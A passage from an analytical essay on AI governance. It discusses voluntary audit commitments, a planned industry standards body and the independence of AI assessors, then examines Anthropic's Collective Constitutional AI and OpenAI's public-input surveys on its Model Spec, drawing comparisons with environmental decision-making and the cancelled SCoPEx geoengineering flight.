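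Having dates is better than having none, and it will be obvious if a company has no auditor in January. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Those standards are internal, so an auditor who checks compliance may find that a company has followed its rules perfectly even though the rules are weak.

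It is also unclear how much work counts as an audit. OpenAI says its embedded pilot is part of how it is keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a company could satisfy the accord with a few months of work on questions it had agreed to in advance.

### A standards body run by the industry

Common standards might come from an organisation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and investment firms. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of compute. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working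 on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies later decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would therefore lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI company that disliked a test result could leave a voluntary body and release its model anyway.

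Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. As a smaller competitor he has an interest, but the concern is reasonable. If every model needed a $20 million test, the three founding companies could easily afford it, while a small company might have to stop building its own models. The body could address this by charging companies according to their size and giving smaller developers and independent experts a share of the votes. These changes would not fix the lack of enforcement, which needs a law.

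### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

These arrangements all make assessors depend on the companies to some degree, but in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers compute and equipment | Six-week term; OpenAI decides on extra access |
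| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR took no fee; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic could refuse requests for access |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Presumably each company, which hires the auditor | Presumably each company |
| Planned standards body | Not settled | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Not settled |

Refusing a fee is a sensible precaution, given how often company-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor. But an unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission to return, as METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate its agents. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an assessor can speak out despite this dependence, but METR may be in a stronger position than most. It says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could survive losing access to one of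 them. A small auditing firm that criticised its one large client could lose much of its income.

The accord's auditors look the most exposed to company pressure, because a company can choose its auditor, pay it and presumably replace it after a bad report. Companies could not hire or dismiss the government evaluators proposed in Congress, though officials could misuse the access. Even without a new law, companies could protect their auditors by appointing them for several years and letting an independent board committee choose them. They could also explain publicly why an auditor left. Publicly traded American companies already have to report a change of financial auditor within days, including any recent disagreement over the accounts.

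## Asking the public how AI models should behave

An embedded assessor can find out whether a model behaves as its developer intended, but companies have mostly decided for themselves what that intended behavior should be. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how AI models should behave. This is a form of early involvement, because a company can put the answers into its written rules before it trains a model on those rules, and rewriting a rule takes almost no effort.

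### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic uses a training method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles, the "constitution". The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. The judge's choices replace many of the human ratings used in ordinary training with human feedback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, argues that the public can understand and debate such a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters.

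In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't match them on race. The researchers excluded the people who knew least about AI, those who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot that included them had produced poor data.

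The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants normally had to vote on 30 before they could add one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes each.

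The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was fair for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report it, so the proposal would now deserve a vote.

**Choosing the principles.** The Polis software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, with about two-thirds in one and a third in the other. Each statement got a score for "group-aware consensus":

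score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The cutoff was a score of 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

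*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement weakens this objection, because a statement can have majority support and still fail. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, almost 70% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.27. To reach the required 0.723, a statement needs the support of at least 72.3% of each group, even if the other group is unanimous.

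But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If a rule would hurt 5% of people, spread evenly between the two groups, it can still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, even if all of them vote against it. Very small minorities therefore depend on the goodwill of everyone else. Participants showed some here, since the public constitution asks for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution didn't specifically mention.

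### What the public's rules changed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and it described good behaviour to aim for more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. This comparison is much better controlled than most in research on early involvement.

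| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two models were about equally capable. The human ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap of 22 points means that people would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's constitution therefore has a slight advantage in harmlessness, which the researchers call only just statistically significant. (Their table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text treats a higher score as better.)

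The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given. For example, a model might read that a young man and an old man both rang a computer helpline, then have to say which of them was bad with technology. A biased model picks the old man, while an unbiased one replies that there isn't enough information. The model trained on the public's rules did better in every category, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

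The result is encouraging, but there was only one model of each kind, and another pair might have differed by more or less. The nine categories also aren't independent evidence, because a single habit could improve the results in all of them. For example, a model that has learned to be objective may be readier to admit that it doesn't know. A lower test score is evidence that the model changed, but it doesn't show that fewer people are harmed.

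The same habit may explain why the model with the public's rules was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, when answering questions from American opinion polls. It declined to give an opinion more often. Apparently many Americans don't want a chatbot to have political opinions. On factual questions, the same model was more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

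Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. The constitution also gave no guidance for cases where two principles conflict, which left the model to decide.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have released the public version, which Huang and colleagues present only as an experiment. However, in the model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution. One principle out of 95 ideas is a small result, but it is a documented change to a product that many people used.

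### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In February 2025 the company reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to it (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). A fuller exercise followed in August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language, and they did not have to read the Model Spec. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking.

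This method has an advantage over voting on principles, because people who choose between four actual answers about abortion or vaccines have to decide what an AI should say about a disputed topic. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, and the high consensus in Anthropic's exercise may be partly due to statements as vague as that.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

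The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's rankings, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec. If people still agreed with its rankings 78% of the time, the Model Spec would explain little of the agreement.

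To turn the rankings into rules, OpenAI used a reasoning model to propose changes that would bring the document closer to the participants' views. A researcher also read the responses, wrote proposals by hand, and identified preferences the model had missed, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect hints of suicide. The proposals then went through internal review.

One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording of the rule. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party.

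OpenAI turned down two widely supported proposals, at least for the time being. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company thought this would make it too easy to target voters individually on a huge scale. A large share wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection to this in principle, but wanted better safeguards before allowing it.

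These are good reasons, because someone judging one conversation at a time has no cause to think about what happens when a campaign sends ten million different messages, or about children who claim to be adults. But the change OpenAI adopted mostly clarifies something the Model Spec already allowed, while OpenAI deferred the proposals that would have made a bigger difference. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) concludes that OpenAI still decides its models' fundamental values. OpenAI's own account supports this, since the company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions.

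#### The 2026 follow-up

In January 2026, OpenAI published a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It turns the reasons that the same participants had given into lists of criteria for what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. The full version covers 986 prompts and has about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, so it omits this disagreement.

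Another study tested the lists on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. This is roughly what one would expect if people disagree, since a single list can't match everyone's preferences.

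Hitzig and colleagues offer *CoVal* as a tool for studying disagreement and comparing models, and don't use it to propose new rules. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

### Evidence from environmental decisions

Two exercises by AI companies can't show whether public participation generally leads to better decisions, but environmental policy has a much longer record of it. Newig (2019) presented an early version of a meta-analysis of published case studies. The final version covers 305 public decisions on plans, agreements, permits and similar matters in 22 Western democracies.

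The original studies were mostly narratives, so the researchers used a common coding scheme to turn each one into numbers. They scored three features of participation: how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how much power participants had to shape the decision, and how well the process represented the groups with a stake in it. They also scored how strongly the resulting decision protected the environment, and used regression to see which features were associated with stronger protection.

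All three did to some extent, but power, meaning how much people could affect the decision, was the most reliable predictor. Intensive communication went with better protection of nature, but not with better protection of people's health from pollution.

An agency that cares about the environment may also be keener to share power, so benefits that seem to come from participation may come from the agency's own good intentions. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the agency's goals, which makes this explanation less likely, though coders can only estimate those goals from written accounts. The result is best read as a consistent association, not as a simple measure of how much cleaner a river gets when the public has a vote. The scores also describe what a plan or permit required, and many plans are not carried out.

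Participants' own attitudes to the environment were another strong predictor, which limits what the finding means for AI. Giving people power moves a decision towards what they want, which benefits rivers when people want greener rivers. But if they want personalised political propaganda, as many of OpenAI's participants did, a company that shares power will have to produce it or find a way to refuse.

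### The geoengineering flight that never took off

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) shows what can happen when the people affected are involved late. The project began in 2017 and was meant to study solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Its first test flight was due in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in far northern Sweden. The flight would have tested only whether the balloon could carry the equipment, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), and The Harvard Crimson reported that it would have released no particles.

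Early in 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of Sweden and neighbouring countries, wrote to object to the plan. The council called it "a real moral hazard", The Harvard Crimson later reported. In debates about geoengineering, the term usually means that the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The council saw "no acceptable reasons" for running the project in Sweden or anywhere else.

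The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight that spring with Harvard's agreement. The project's advisory committee recommended that flights in Sweden wait for a public discussion that included Indigenous people, and Harvard's research team, the Keutsch Group, supported this. By then the team had chosen the country, the launch site and the month.

The experiment never flew. David Keith, one of its leaders, left Harvard in 2023, and in March 2024 the university announced that Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, was no longer pursuing it. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* blamed the lack of field tests on opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The Indigenous Environmental Network (2024) welcomed the news as the result of years of resistance.

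The council's letter suggests that earlier consultation would not have saved the project. The council objected to the purpose of the research, and no change to the balloon or the launch site would have met that objection. Asking in 2017 might only have ended the Swedish plan sooner, but that would still have been useful, because the team could have spent those years on laboratory work or on looking for a place where people wanted the experiment.

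Unlike the AI companies' participants, the Saami Council could also object to the whole project and take its objection to a launch company that was free to turn the project down. Anthropic's participants could vote on how a chatbot should behave, but not on whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a company's wider decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

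### Consultation for show

A company can consult the public and gain a reputation for listening without conceding anything. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, advises governments to consult citizens only when they can affect the decision (OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*). Its principles also call for a public commitment to respond to participants' recommendations or act on them.

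OpenAI does fairly well on the second point, since it published proposals it had refused, along with its reasons. Anthropic released its data and code, so anyone can check how it chose the principles. Neither company appears to have promised in advance to adopt anything, and neither exercise has produced a clear case of a company doing something to its own disadvantage because the public wanted it. The companies may have been sincere, but a company that wanted only the publicity would have behaved the same way so far.

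A company could remove much of the doubt by, for example, promising beforehand to adopt any proposal above a certain level of support unless it publishes a reason not to within 90 days. It could then ask the participants whether the reason persuades them. OpenAI didn't even check its final proposals with the people whose views they were supposed to reflect. It could have reached many of them, since 685 came back for the *CoVal* study.

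### How much authority do 1,000 people have?

A random sample of 1,000 people can measure broad opinion on one question with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but no participant in Anthropic's exercise voted on every statement. If all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each got about 139 on average, including roughly 49 from the smaller group. If 85% of those 49 agreed, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The most popular principles would probably have survived a second vote, but those near the cutoff were included partly by chance.

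OpenAI's sample was spread more thinly, with fewer than 700 people across 18 countries outside the United States. That averages under 40 per country, far too few to say what Kenyans or Chileans want.

A bigger survey would solve the statistical problem without adding much authority. The US Senate has only 100 members, and a jury usually has 12. When people accept their decisions, it is because the law settles who chooses them, what they can decide and how to challenge the result. Senators and jurors also hear arguments before they vote. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements but couldn't discuss them, and OpenAI's participants ranked answers on their own. Huang and colleagues think that discussion might produce a more considered public view, and they don't claim that their sample represents Americans as a whole. A panel of 100 people who had heard the arguments and could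 delay a change to a company's rules would have a better claim to authority than a survey of a million people that the company could ignore.
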